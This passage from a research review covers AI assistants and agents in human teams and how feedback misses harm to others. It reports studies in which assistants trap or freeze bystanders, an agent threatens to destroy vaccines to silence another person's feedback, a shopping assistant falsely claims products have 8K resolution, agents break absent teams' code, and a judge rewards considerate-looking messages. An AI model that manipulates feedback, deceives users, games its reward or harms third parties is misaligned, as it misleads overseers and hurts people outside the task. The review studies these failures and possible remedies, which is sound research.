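so the bystander must lose empowerment whenever ηδ_B is greater than ε. For example, an assistant in the workshop might hand the shared tool to its user, C, whenever it can. C can then make four parts instead of two and gains 1 bit, while B loses 1 bit. If the assistant does this ten times more than the reference and its other actions return at most 3 bits to B, B loses at least 7 bits.

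In an important special case, the assistant closes a bottleneck, such as a corridor, so the bystander can no longer reach some places. The theorem assumes that the assistant keeps choosing such actions, so only experiments can show how often training leads it to do so.

For those experiments, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small rooms with walls, boxes and goals. The user and the bystander earn separate rewards for reaching their goals, and both can stand on the same goal at once, so they have no reason to compete for it. Only the assistant can move boxes. An assistant that raises empowerment doesn't know either person's goal.

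In one room, the assistant gave the user more space by pushing a box into a hallway, which trapped the bystander. The assistant could have pulled the box back but never did. It would have helped the user just as much by moving out of the way without touching the box. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 versions of this room with different positions for the keys and goals. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box.

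In the revised paper's wider set of environments, assistants disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of cases, depending on what they were trained to maximise and what they could do. The objective alone did not explain the problem, since in the four rooms that the original paper examined closely, the assistant disempowered the bystander whether it maximised empowerment, Du and colleagues' approximation of it, or either of two measures of choice.

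Limiting the assistant's abilities did not reliably protect the bystander either. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less, yet harmed the bystander about as much. Another assistant had no body, so it could not get in anyone's way itself, but it could move any box from a distance and still disempowered the bystander. When it could also freeze the bystander for four steps, it learned to do so more often as training went on. Its reward did not refer to the bystander, but freezing the bystander made them interfere less with the user.

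These percentages don't predict how often assistants would harm people in ordinary buildings. The harm depends on a bottleneck that the assistant can control, and the program that generates the rooms starts the user in a spot with few exits and places boxes beside it. The simulated people also follow fixed route-planning programs that don't adapt to the assistant. A real bystander might ask it to move the box or learn to leave the hallway early, and a real user might notice the problem and object. The experiments therefore show what the reward encourages when nobody responds to the assistant's behavior.

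The obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant did harm, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander's reward also rose, but the user's fell. Yang and colleagues leave open whether this is a failure to help the user or a fair consequence of sharing the space. The assistant also has to know what every bystander can do, which gets harder with more bystanders.

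A sum doesn't prevent unequal results, because one person's gain can cancel another's loss. In the workshop, handing the tool from B to C leaves the total number of bits unchanged. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that favours the people with the least power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × Iₕ)

Here Iₕ is person h's power in bits, and ξ sets how strongly the measure penalises inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each give P = 1. If one has 3 bits and the other 1, the sum is the same but P falls to 0.68. With ξ = 3, no gain for seven other people who start with 1 bit each can make up for taking one person's last bit of choice. This setting would rule out permanently trapping one bystander for the convenience of a few users, but it might also stop an assistant from closing a corridor for a good reason. Heitzig and Potham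 have not yet tested the measure in experiments.

### When more options are not what a teammate wants

People who commit to a goal often give up other options. Myers and colleagues point out that having a child leaves a family with fewer places to go on holiday, but an assistant should not discourage people from having children. Similarly, if B's job never requires the shared tool, returning it preserves an option that B will not use.

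Bits also measure how many outcomes a person can choose between, not how much the choice matters. Losing access to a fire exit could reduce this measure by no more bits than losing access to a second cupboard.

Too many options can make it harder to get what one wants. Heitzig and Potham therefore count the goals that a person can actually achieve, allowing for mistakes. In their measure, a person's power is

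Iₕ = log₂ Σ C²

where C is the chance of achieving each goal, with a discount for delay. They use squares because they consider two certain outcomes worth more than several uncertain ones. Take a person who picks the right item from two about 95% of the time and makes more mistakes as the list grows. Under their model, the best list for this person has about 19 items. A longer one would lower the person's power, whereas ordinary empowerment would keep rising, because it assumes that people never choose by mistake.

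The same measure gives an assistant a reason to check before acting. If a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and delay does little harm, the best policy in one of Heitzig and Potham's examples is to ask for confirmation once. The assistant also has a reason to make binding promises, which limit its own freedom but increase people's, because they can plan better when they know what it will do. If robot A always returns the tool by noon, B can plan an afternoon job that needs it.

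Even so, such an assistant might not be honest. Heitzig and Potham expect that it could give people false beliefs about one another if doing so helped those people achieve more of their goals, for example by persuading each of two people that the other will cooperate. It might also prevent people from destroying it, because they would then lose its help permanently.

People's feedback could show which options matter to them. Heitzig and Potham suggest giving each possible goal a weight that reflects how likely the person is to have it, and updating the weights as the assistant learns. An assistant that learned slowly would protect almost everything a person might want to do, while one that learned quickly would concentrate on a few likely goals. The faster learner would be more useful when it was right, but it could make the mistake Du and colleagues observed of putting a block on top of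 the real goal.

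## When the person giving feedback is also a teammate

In most of the experiments so far, the evaluator did not take part in the task. In a workshop or an office, the evaluator often works with the agent. The agent changes how the evaluator works, the evaluator judges the agent under those changed conditions, and that judgement is used in the agent's next round of training.

### How adaptation changes a rating

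Suppose that a person takes robot B's place, with the same tools and scores, and compares shifts by how well they went for B. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance that B prefers a shift in which A returned the shared tool to one in which A kept it:

| What B does | B's score if A returns the tool | B's score if A keeps it | Chance that B prefers the returned tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for the shared tool | 5 | −1 | 99.8% |
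| Uses the hand tool if the rack is empty | 5 | 2 | 95% |
| Always uses the hand tool | 2 | 2 | 50% |

As B adapts, the feedback against keeping the tool weakens and then disappears, although A hasn't changed. If A's reward also counts its own work, A will then learn to keep the tool. The rack stays empty, so B has no reason to go back to it. By then the team total is also higher when A keeps the tool, at 6 points rather than 4, and the pair are stuck below the 7 points they could reach if both changed their habits.

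Scores on a fixed scale can also mislead. When A keeps the tool, B's result rises from −1 to 2 once B has found the hand tool. A developer who saw B's ratings improve might credit a change made to A that week, such as a new route across the floor. Asking B to rate the old and new versions of A in the same week would help separate the two explanations.

### Human flexibility

Bhambri, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming*, extended preference learning to a team of one agent and one person. The person takes part in the task and compares recordings of the team. They use "human flexibility" to mean how many different policies the person is willing to follow. They also varied for how much of the training the agent had access to the person's actual actions. In "specified orchestration", the person follows a single policy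 and the agent has access to it throughout. They treat this as a rough upper limit on how well preference learning could work in such a team.

Specified orchestration would also make B's ratings easier to interpret, because a change in the ratings could not come from B's habits. But a person following one fixed policy would keep waiting for the shared tool instead of picking up the hand tool.

Twenty people played a cooking game with a helper agent, once with a fixed plan and once without one, when they had to adapt to the helper. With the plan, all of them finished the task. Without it, six took the bowl from the station where the helper passed things, and only two of those six finished. The ten who fetched a bowl themselves all finished. The paper does not account for the other four. Its figures for the extra time people needed without a plan range from about 30 to 47 seconds. Average frustration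 with deciding what to do next was 2.75 out of 5 without a plan and 2.2 with one.

These differences may not be due to flexibility alone. The fixed plan came with the next action highlighted in red, so people had less to work out. The paper also doesn't mention varying the order of the two arrangements, so practice may have helped people in the second. The ten people who fetched their own bowls still matter, because a rating of the finished soup would credit the helper with a result those people achieved by working around it.

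Bhambri and colleagues then trained agents with simulated partners, and a program supplied the preferences. In the locomotion tests, the agent controlled some of a robot's joints and the partner controlled the rest. In one of these tests, each controlled one leg and they had to make the robot walk. In the driving tasks, the agent had to overtake and merge into the partner's lane.

Agents did best under specified orchestration. They did worse when the partner switched between three policies from one episode to the next, especially with a running robot that needed the agent and its partner to cooperate. They did much worse without access to the partner's actions, and when access ended partway through training, performance fell immediately. The agents replaced the missing actions with random ones, so these results measure performance with no model of the partner at all. Agents that made a reasonable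 guess about the partner might do much better. But full access might require a real person to keep acting for millions of steps.

Neither part of the work tests an agent learning from a teammate who is also adapting to it. The simulated partners did not adapt to the agent, and the feedback from the twenty people was not used to train an agent.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations* (2022), Verma and Acar trained agents on live feedback from an observer rather than a teammate. In their game, two agents shoot at descending spaceships. Each ship takes 160 hits, and the reward is highest when the agents share the hits equally. An equal split earns each agent 10 points, while a 75% to 25% split earns them 7.5 and 2.5. The observer, a volunteer, pressed a key when the agents seemed to be cooperating, which added 1 point to the reward.

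Agents that received feedback in the first 60 of 150 games earned almost twice as much on average as agents that received none. Feedback in only 10 or 20 games made little difference. The researchers had to slow the game down for the volunteer, and they added a pause after each destroyed ship because the volunteer tended to keep pressing the key. A volunteer who was also aiming one of the cannons would probably have given less accurate feedback.

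### Influencing the people other agents learn from

An agent can also gain by influencing people who train other agents, because their feedback determines what those agents do. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, illustrate this with two teams, each made up of a person and an AI agent, that produce two types of vaccine. The value of the vaccines to a person is

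R = θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of each type, and θ, between 0 and 1, is how much the person favours type 1. The agents don't know θ. Each person states which type they prefer, and the agents then make either 90 of one type or 50 of each. Fifty of each is always worth 50. Ninety of type 1 is worth 90θ, which is better only if θ is above 5/9.

Suppose one batch serves both teams, and θ is 0.8 for Maya on the first team and 0.2 for Tom on the second. Fifty of each type is worth 50 points to each person, while 90 of type 1 is worth 72 to Maya and 18 to Tom. Maya's agent can gain 22 points for her if Tom's agent never learns what Tom wants. In Ward and colleagues' example, the first agent threatens to destroy all the vaccines, and the second person's best response is to give in and withhold honest feedback.

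In an informal account under the same title, Ward (2022) defines the incentives involved. An agent has an influence incentive over something if that thing would have turned out differently had the agent not followed its best policy, whichever best responses the other players had chosen. When the agent influences another player's action, Ward calls this a manipulation incentive if it leaves that player worse off and a cooperation incentive if it leaves that player better off.

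The definition includes influence that is only a side effect. If keeping the shared tool is best for A, A has a manipulation incentive over B's choice of tool, even though A gains nothing from B's switch. The definition is therefore broader than the everyday meaning of manipulation, though it is narrower in one respect, because a lie that left B no worse off would not count.

Ward and colleagues propose a "shared value prior", which has the agents assume that different people want similar things. In the vaccine example, the agents assume that the two values of θ differ by less than 1/18. If the two people prefer different types, one θ must be above 1/2 and the other below it, so both lie between 4/9 and 5/9. Fifty of each type is then best for both people. If Maya's θ were 0.53, for example, 90 of type 1 would be worth only 47.7 to her, less than fifty of each. The second person's statement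 now helps the first agent serve its own user, so the agent would do worse by suppressing it.

With Maya at 0.8 and Tom at 0.2, the assumption is false. The agents would conclude that the two nearly agree and make 50 of each. This is worth 100 points in total, compared with 90 for a batch of type 1, but it depends on Maya's agent being wrong about her. Once the agent learned that her θ was 0.8, the threat would be worth making again. A looser assumption would not solve this. If the agent could guess that Maya's θ was 0.6, it would expect 54 points from a batch of type 1 and could again gain by silencing Tom. The prior therefore works best when people nearly agree, which is also when agents have the least to gain from manipulation.

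The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a similar objection in a comment on Ward's account, calling the prior a temporary solution at best. Ward agreed that this was a problem and was unsure whether to endorse the prior, but thought an assumption that encourages cooperation was the right type of solution. Ward and colleagues also warn that an agent with this prior might interrogate people on the other team for information.

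Ward also proved that manipulation can make feedback useless as evidence. If an agent can make people behave in any way it likes, and what it makes them do doesn't depend on what they want, a learner can infer nothing about their preferences from their behaviour. This is also true if nobody is manipulating them but the learner cannot rule it out. In practice, agents have less control than this, so some information would remain. The work is theoretical, and the vaccine game is its only example.

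### Experiments with AI teammates

Threats are an extreme case, but experiments with people show that an AI teammate's manner alone can change how a group works. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), 905 people held ten-minute text discussions in groups of three. Some groups were entirely human, while others included one or two AI agents with a supportive or contrarian style. Nobody told the participants that AI might be involved, and they correctly identified only 31% of the AI teammates.

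Psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without being punished, was 0.67 standard deviations lower in groups of two people and one contrarian agent than in all-human groups. Discussion quality, scored from transcripts, was 0.86 standard deviations lower. A supportive agent raised discussion quality by 0.59 and had no clear effect on safety. But people who had worked with one contrarian agent improved their own answers on a task about surviving in the cold by 0.88 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups.

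An AI partner can also change how people divide the work. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, paired 2,234 people with either another person or an agent running on GPT-4o, and gave them 40 minutes to create advertisements. People with an AI partner:

- produced 50% more advertisements each
- sent 56% more messages, with a smaller share of social and emotional ones
- made 73% fewer direct edits to the text
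- delegated 17% more of the work

Their text was better, but their images were worse and their advertisements were more alike. The experiment did not include people working alone, so it can't show how much of the extra output came from the AI and how much from not having to coordinate with another person. GPT-4o is also an old model, and people might delegate more to current ones.

More messages to an AI partner don't necessarily mean more communication within a team. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with an AI member communicated less often and more briefly than all-human teams. As the task got harder, all-human teams talked slightly more, while mixed teams talked less.

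Some effects reach people who never work with the AI. Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025), in *Super Mario Meets AI*, added automated players to teams in a cooperative video game. The AI played better than people, yet the teams did worse. According to an interview about the experiment, *When AI Teammates Come on Board* (2024), 84% of respondents preferred human teammates, and surveys linked the AI to lower team sociability, motivation, effort and trust. All-human teams in the same experimental "firm" also did worse in the first round after the AI players were added. Their losses contributed as much to the firm's decline as those of the teams with an AI player.

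However, AI teammates do not always make people less committed. In an experiment with about 300 people, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that participants took more responsibility on themselves when their partner was an AI (an average rating of 47.8) than when their partner was human (40.8), a small difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. *Generative AI as a Teammate* (Matussek, Wendland and Hendriks, 2026) found that some people left work to the AI, but most used it to develop their own ideas. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), groups of three people and one programmed player decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Cooperation depended on how the group behaved, not on whether the programmed player was labelled human or AI.

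### When the agent changes what people want

After months of using the hand tool, B might come to prefer it. A would then have changed B's preferences as well as B's habits, and it is unclear whether A should serve B's old preferences or the new ones.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a model in which the person's reward function can change from step to step, partly because of the agent's actions. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores this at −100 at first, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores it at +100. A system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will show him conspiracy theories every time, earning −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 over ten steps. By Bob's original standards, the same ten steps are worth −1,000.

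Using only Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist when training began, the system would keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system would often do nothing. They also point out that the same ratings could describe a change that most people would welcome, so the ratings alone can't determine whether a change is undesirable.

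Real conversations can produce a similar conflict between ratings and other people's interests. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people on sycophancy, AI systems' tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. When an AI took users' side in a conflict, they became more convinced that they were right. Their willingness to repair the relationship was 28% and 21% lower in two experiments with imagined conflicts, and 10% lower in the third, where 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own.

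People nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9% higher in the two experiments reported by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint). The other person in the conflict gave no rating. Training on such ratings would reward the AI for replies that make users less likely to apologize. The experiments measured intentions after a single exchange, so the lasting effect on relationships is unknown.

An agent can also change whom people turn to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. In those experiments, they made the choice immediately after sharing, so the shift could have been temporary.

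Preferences also change without an agent's influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that some people's moral judgements shifted between sessions, and that some changed how they made decisions much more than others did. Measuring an agent's influence therefore requires a comparison group that didn't work with the agent.

Some preferences seem stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written roughly 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that their description still represented their preferences. But seeing their old answers may have encouraged them to agree. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and people failed to notice 91% of the swaps. If people accept choices they never made, they may also accept old answers they would no longer give.

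*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under a baseline policy. The right baseline depends on the setting. For an AI tutor, it might be a human tutor, since students' preferences should change as they learn.

### What ordinary ratings would detect

An ordinary rating is a score or comparison that someone gives after working with an agent, based on how well the work went. Such ratings would detect some of these effects and miss others:

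| Effect | Would an ordinary rating detect it? |
|---|---|
| The agent obstructs the person rating it | Yes at first, then less as the person adapts |
| People feel less safe speaking up | Unreliably |
| People delegate more and edit less | No, if the finished work is good |
| Different teams' work becomes more alike | No, because each person sees only their own team's work |
| Teams without the AI do worse | No, because they don't rate it |
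| Someone on another team withholds honest feedback | No, because the missing feedback leaves no trace |
| A user becomes less willing to apologise | No, and the rating may rise |

The second row is uncertain because the drop in satisfaction that Yan and colleagues measured was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. People's satisfaction with the teamwork was 0.41 standard deviations lower with one contrarian agent. The effect was much clearer in their answers about psychological safety than in their answers about general satisfaction.

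The standard test of a reward model, which measures how often it correctly predicts people's choices, may not reveal errors in the feedback. When Wu corrupted the training labels of several reward models, the reward signal fell by half once between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, but their accuracy on the standard test hardly changed.

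## Showing evaluators and agents the consequences for others

Ordinary ratings miss many effects on others because one person usually judges one agent's work as soon as the agent finishes, and only the training program receives the rating. Developers can change each of these conditions.

### Four choices about feedback

| Choice | Options | Why it matters in the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | A user, an affected teammate, an outside evaluator or an automatic check | B notices a missing tool that A's user has no reason to look for |
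| What they see | One agent, the team, or a comparison with another course of events | Only a comparison shows that B could have scored 5 instead of 2 |
| When they judge | At once, or after consequences appear | B's loss comes in its next shift, and hoarding starts later still |
| Who receives the result | The agent, its teammates or the training program | A can act on an explanation immediately, but may need training to form a habit |

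An outside evaluator has to guess what matters to the people affected, and outsiders often disagree. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 230 people to compare plans for repairing harm that an AI agent had done on a computer. On the 130 pairs that two people judged independently, their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People generally preferred quick, narrowly targeted repairs to thorough ones, but somebody who had lost their own files might well choose differently.

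An automatic check gives the same verdict every time, but it covers only the harms that its author thought to test for.

### Telling agents about harm to absent teams

*The Helpful Agent Problem* tested feedback from automatic checks in FavorBench, a set of small software projects. Two language-model agents worked on separate tasks in the same project and earned points only for their own results. Other teams' programs depended on some of the same files, but those teams took no part. The agents often helped each other outside the intended process.

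Half of the scored tasks were traps, in which the obvious way to help would break an absent team's program, but there was always a safe alternative. For example, some programs identify the entries in a shared list by position, so inserting a new entry in the middle changes what the later positions mean, while adding it at the end harms nobody. The tests that the agents could run still passed after a harmful change, so the agents had no warning. The researchers counted a favour as harmful if an absent team's tests failed and undoing the favour made them pass.

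Each run began with two warm-up tasks in which a reviewer checked changes. In some runs these tasks were harmless, while in others they were traps and the reviewer rejected harmful changes. The table shows how often favours on later trap tasks did harm.

| Model | After harmless warm-ups | After trap warm-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.2% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.3% | 52.3% |
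| GPT-6 Luna | 49.7% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Claude usually found the safe alternative. The other three models did much less harm after the trap warm-ups, which suggests they learned something from one or two early refusals.

The researchers then tried three remedies on GPT-6 Luna, with 20 runs of ten trap tasks for each. The first was a penalty, in which the agents read that both would lose 10 points for every failed test of an absent team and saw a running record of their losses. The second was a report after each task that listed the failed tests, the shared files that had caused the failures and the agent that had edited them. The third, "causal feedback", also identified the exact item in the file that had caused the failure. To find it, the program restored that item alone and checked whether the failed test then passed. This resembles assigning credit by re-running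 a conversation with one message replaced.

| Remedy | Tasks with a favour | Share of favours that did harm | Harmful favours in 200 tasks | Safe favours in 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 107 |
| Report | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 123 |
| Causal feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 138 |

The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the percentages. The penalty left the fewest harmful favours, but it made the agents help less often. In one task, an agent with the penalty avoided a change that it had made safely without the penalty. Causal feedback left about as many harmful favours as the penalty and 31 more safe ones, so it looks like the better remedy unless a broken program is much worse than an unfinished task.

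The comparison is not entirely fair, because the agents with the penalty were also told repeatedly about the harm. The penalty also applied to both agents, whichever one had made the change, which could diffuse responsibility. The difference in results between the two kinds of report is small enough to be due to chance. The simpler report already named the file at fault, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra detail helped.

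All three remedies worked through text that the agents read during the run. The model wasn't trained on the penalties or reports, so a fresh copy would start without what the agents had learned. The agents could also do harm before the first report arrived. It is not yet known whether training on such reports would create a lasting habit, or whether the reports would help other models as much.

Checking a change before it takes effect can prevent that first harm. In ten further runs with a reviewer always available, the agents did no favours outside the process, and the agent that needed a change completed 93% of its tasks. However, the reviewer was a program that approved only harmless changes, and few real reviewers could guarantee that.

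### Judging with hindsight

FavorBench's tests found the damage as soon as a task ended. When consequences take longer, an evaluator who judges immediately has to predict them, and the agent can influence that prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by showing evaluators what happened next.

In one experiment, language models learned to advise shoppers. The assistant could see each product's features, while the shopper had to ask about them. One version learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation. The other learned from "hindsight" ratings, given after a simulation had shown whether the purchase met the shopper's needs. A language model played the shopper and gave the ratings during training.

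When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available had it. The assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

The researchers then tested finished assistants on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The usefulness score runs from −1 for an unsuitable purchase to 1 for the cheapest suitable one, with 0 for buying nothing.

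| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome were almost equal, so they would not have revealed that one assistant was misleading people.

This can work even with an imperfect simulation because Liang and colleagues keep the assistant's claims out of the model that generates the outcome. A false claim can still persuade the shopper to buy the television, but it can't make the simulated television meet the requirement. Errors in the simulation may make the ratings less accurate, but they don't reward the assistant for lying.

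Hindsight only covers the outcome of the choice a person made. In the study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so a shopper whom the assistant wrongly talked out of a good purchase would never find out. Similarly, if robot A told B that the shared tool was broken, B would use the hand tool and wouldn't learn during the rest of the shift whether A was right. To find out, B would need to see a comparison in which it tried the shared tool.

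The shopping simulation also covers only the shopper, whereas *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates effects on people outside the conversation. A language model predicts events that could follow from a piece of advice, identifies groups that might be affected, such as small-business owners, and writes feedback from each group's point of view. The adviser then revises its answer. With the model Vicuna, the revised answers beat those from a debate between several models in 54% to 92% of cases, depending on the safety benchmark. However, no one from those groups took part, so the feedback is a model's guess about their concerns. A developer could use it to decide which people to consult, but not as a substitute for consulting them.

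### Asking the right question afterwards

Seeing the consequences helps an evaluator only if the question it answers uses them. Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) on simulated household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. The judge was JEV, a model that answers questions with a probability. It read the whole record of an attempt and scored every action, and a smaller model trained on those scores and the final result.

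The trained model completed 82.9% of tasks when JEV answered whether each action had helped achieve the goal, and 69.3% when JEV answered, after each action, whether the task would succeed. Training on final results alone gave 72.8%. Because JEV could see the whole record, the second question had the same answer at every step, which gave little information about which actions were useful. With the first question, JEV scored actions that achieved part of the task 0.36 higher on average than actions that changed nothing. With the second, the average difference was only 0.05.

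JEV completed only 42.9% of the tasks when it chose the actions itself, so a judge doesn't have to be good at a job to give useful feedback on it. The queries cost $22 to $30 per training run. These were tasks for one agent, but the same reasoning applies to B. Asking B whether A's use of the tool helped or hindered its work is much more specific than asking whether the shift went well, which also depends on everything else that happened. *HINT-SD* (2026) similarly attaches corrections during training to the steps that need to change, instead of summarising the whole failure.

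### When to give the feedback

Waiting for a result makes it harder to tell which action or agent caused it. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied 26 people commanding aircraft in a naval game. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another how many to use for attack. Players saw their final score at the end of each game, after up to seven minutes of decisions. After a bad result, they often delayed their attacks in the next game, although the timing of their defence had more effect on the score. The researchers inferred from these changes that players were blaming the wrong decisions. The study is small, but it suggests that evaluators need to see the steps between an action and its result, as well as the result.

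Judging during the task avoids the wait but can disrupt work that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a critic to predict when language-model agents would fail. It was good at telling failing runs from successful ones, with a score of 0.94 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. But when its predictions triggered warnings or made agents undo their last action, one agent's success rate at answering questions fell from 64% to 38%. The effect of intervening is

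change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is how often the agent fails without help, r is the share of failures that intervention rescues, and d is the share of successes that it ruins. In a pilot on household tasks, p was 0.89, r was 0.12 and d was 0.56, which gives a gain of about 5 percentage points. With the same r and d, an agent that failed only 40% of the time would lose 29 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring all three on about 50 tasks before using a critic in this way.

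A developer can also have the agent ask people what they want before it acts. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), this prevented early mistakes, but agents stopped asking once they were confident. When people's preferences later changed, the agents kept using their old notes. Correcting the agents after they acted fixed this, but only after they had made a mistake. An agent that once asked B which tool it needed would therefore still benefit from being told when B's needs change.

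### Rewards that look ahead

A training program can simulate what happens after an action and build the result into the reward. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, did this for conversations. Language models trained on ratings of single replies tend to answer immediately, even when a question to the user would save time later. CollabLLM continues the conversation with a simulated user and scores the whole of it:

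reward for a reply = average of R over simulated continuations

R = task score − length penalty + judge's score

The task score might measure how closely a finished document matches the one the user had in mind. The length penalty discourages conversations that take long to read. The last term is another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

On document writing, CollabLLM raised a small Llama model's judged interactivity to 92 out of 100, compared with 62 for the same model with instructions to ask questions. The documents' similarity to their targets improved much less, from 35.0 to 36.8. The gain in interactivity is weak evidence of better collaboration because the reward included a judge's score for engagement. A study in which 201 people wrote documents with different assistants is more convincing. CollabLLM raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time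 they spent by 10.4%.

Wu and colleagues tried looking one, two and three turns ahead, and looking further generally worked better. But *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a short simulation can miss delayed effects, while a long one mixes in the effects of later actions. In the workshop, a simulation of five shifts would end just before B starts to hoard.

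### When a judge rewards the appearance of consideration

A simulated partner can also have a personality, which lets a designer reward an agent for adapting to it. *CollabBench* (2026) trains language models to play two cooperative games with partners who may be anxious, hesitant or reluctant to talk. The agent earns a reward for completing the task, plus a second reward at every step:

step reward = valid output + sending a message + judge's score for this partner

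The first two terms are 0 or 1. The judge, a language model that has read the partner's profile, gives a score between 0 and 1 for qualities such as helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy.

Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way improved its game results by 19.5% on average and its scores for these qualities by 24.4%. Without the second reward, agents also became more efficient, but they gradually stopped communicating and played as if they were alone. Fifteen people then played with the untrained model and both trained versions. Both trained versions finished faster. People rated the version trained with the full reward as more helpful, trustworthy and empathetic, and described the other trained version as efficient but cold.

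This reward could teach an agent to look considerate without being considerate. At every step the agent writes its reasoning, a message and an action, and the judge scores all three. The game carries out only the action, so an agent could earn reward for a kind message that it never sends. Because the formula adds the judge's score to the reward for communicating, an empty message still earns a full point, as much as a perfect score from the judge. The designers had hoped that combining the two would discourage empty chatter.

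In the workshop, A could write that it understands how badly B needs the tool and then keep the tool anyway. Because an agent can influence its evaluators, a judge who read A's words might approve, and so might B if the message arrived. B's output on the next shift would still be lower. *CollabBench* acknowledges that resisting this kind of exploitation is an open problem. One partial remedy would be to hide A's reasoning and messages from some judges and show them only what A did and how B's work went.

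### A feedback protocol for the shared tool

The following protocol applies these ideas to the workshop, with a person in B's place. It is an untested illustration that uses the invented scores from earlier.

| Step | What it detects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Record shifts in which A returns the tool and shifts in which A keeps it, continuing to the end of B's next shift | The missing tool and B's response to it | 1 point of team output each time A keeps the tool, or 4 if B waits |
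| Ask A's evaluator: "In which recording did A get more of its own work done?" | A's gain from keeping the tool | The evaluator's time |
| Ask B: "In which recording did A's use of the tool help your work more?" | B's loss | B's time, including time away from work |
| Ask B: "What did you do differently because of A?" | Workarounds that B's score hides | Somebody has to read the answers |
| Have A's evaluator and B both judge a few of the same pairs on the same question | A careless evaluator, whose answers make differences look small | Extra comparisons |
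| Repeat the test with a teammate A has never met | Habits that suit only B | New recordings and another person's time |

All recordings should start the same way, with the same jobs to do. A coin toss should decide whether A returns or keeps the tool, so that other changes in the workshop, such as B gaining practice, don't consistently favour one choice. Some recordings should come from B's first weeks, before B adapted to an empty rack.

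If B uses the hand tool when the rack is empty, the answers should again imply +2 for A and −3 for B when A keeps the tool, a total of −1. Each evaluator would have to make about 127 comparisons for that result to be twice its standard error. Twelve recordings of each kind can form 144 different pairs, so A would need to keep the tool in only twelve shifts. This assumes that the evaluators' mistakes are independent across pairs, which is optimistic when they see the same recordings repeatedly.

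The training program receives the combined score. A's developers receive B's explanations, and so does A if it can read them. An explanation such as "I used the hand tool because the rack was empty" shows A what to change, as causal feedback did in FavorBench, while the score is used to reinforce behavior during training. Neither evaluator is likely to mention people waiting outside a blocked corridor, so anyone running a workshop with visitors would need to ask the visitors as well.

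The final test pairs A with a new teammate, C. A should return the tool if C needs it and has no hand tool. A should keep the tool if C has no use for it, or if C has a hand tool and would hoard the shared one. An agent that has learned to return the tool every time will get some of these cases wrong. To get them all right, A has to watch C or ask what C needs. Each test should run for at least ten shifts, because a new teammate may start to hoard only after several shifts with an empty rack. The developers should keep C's feedback out of A's training, or they will need to find another unfamiliar teammate for the next test.
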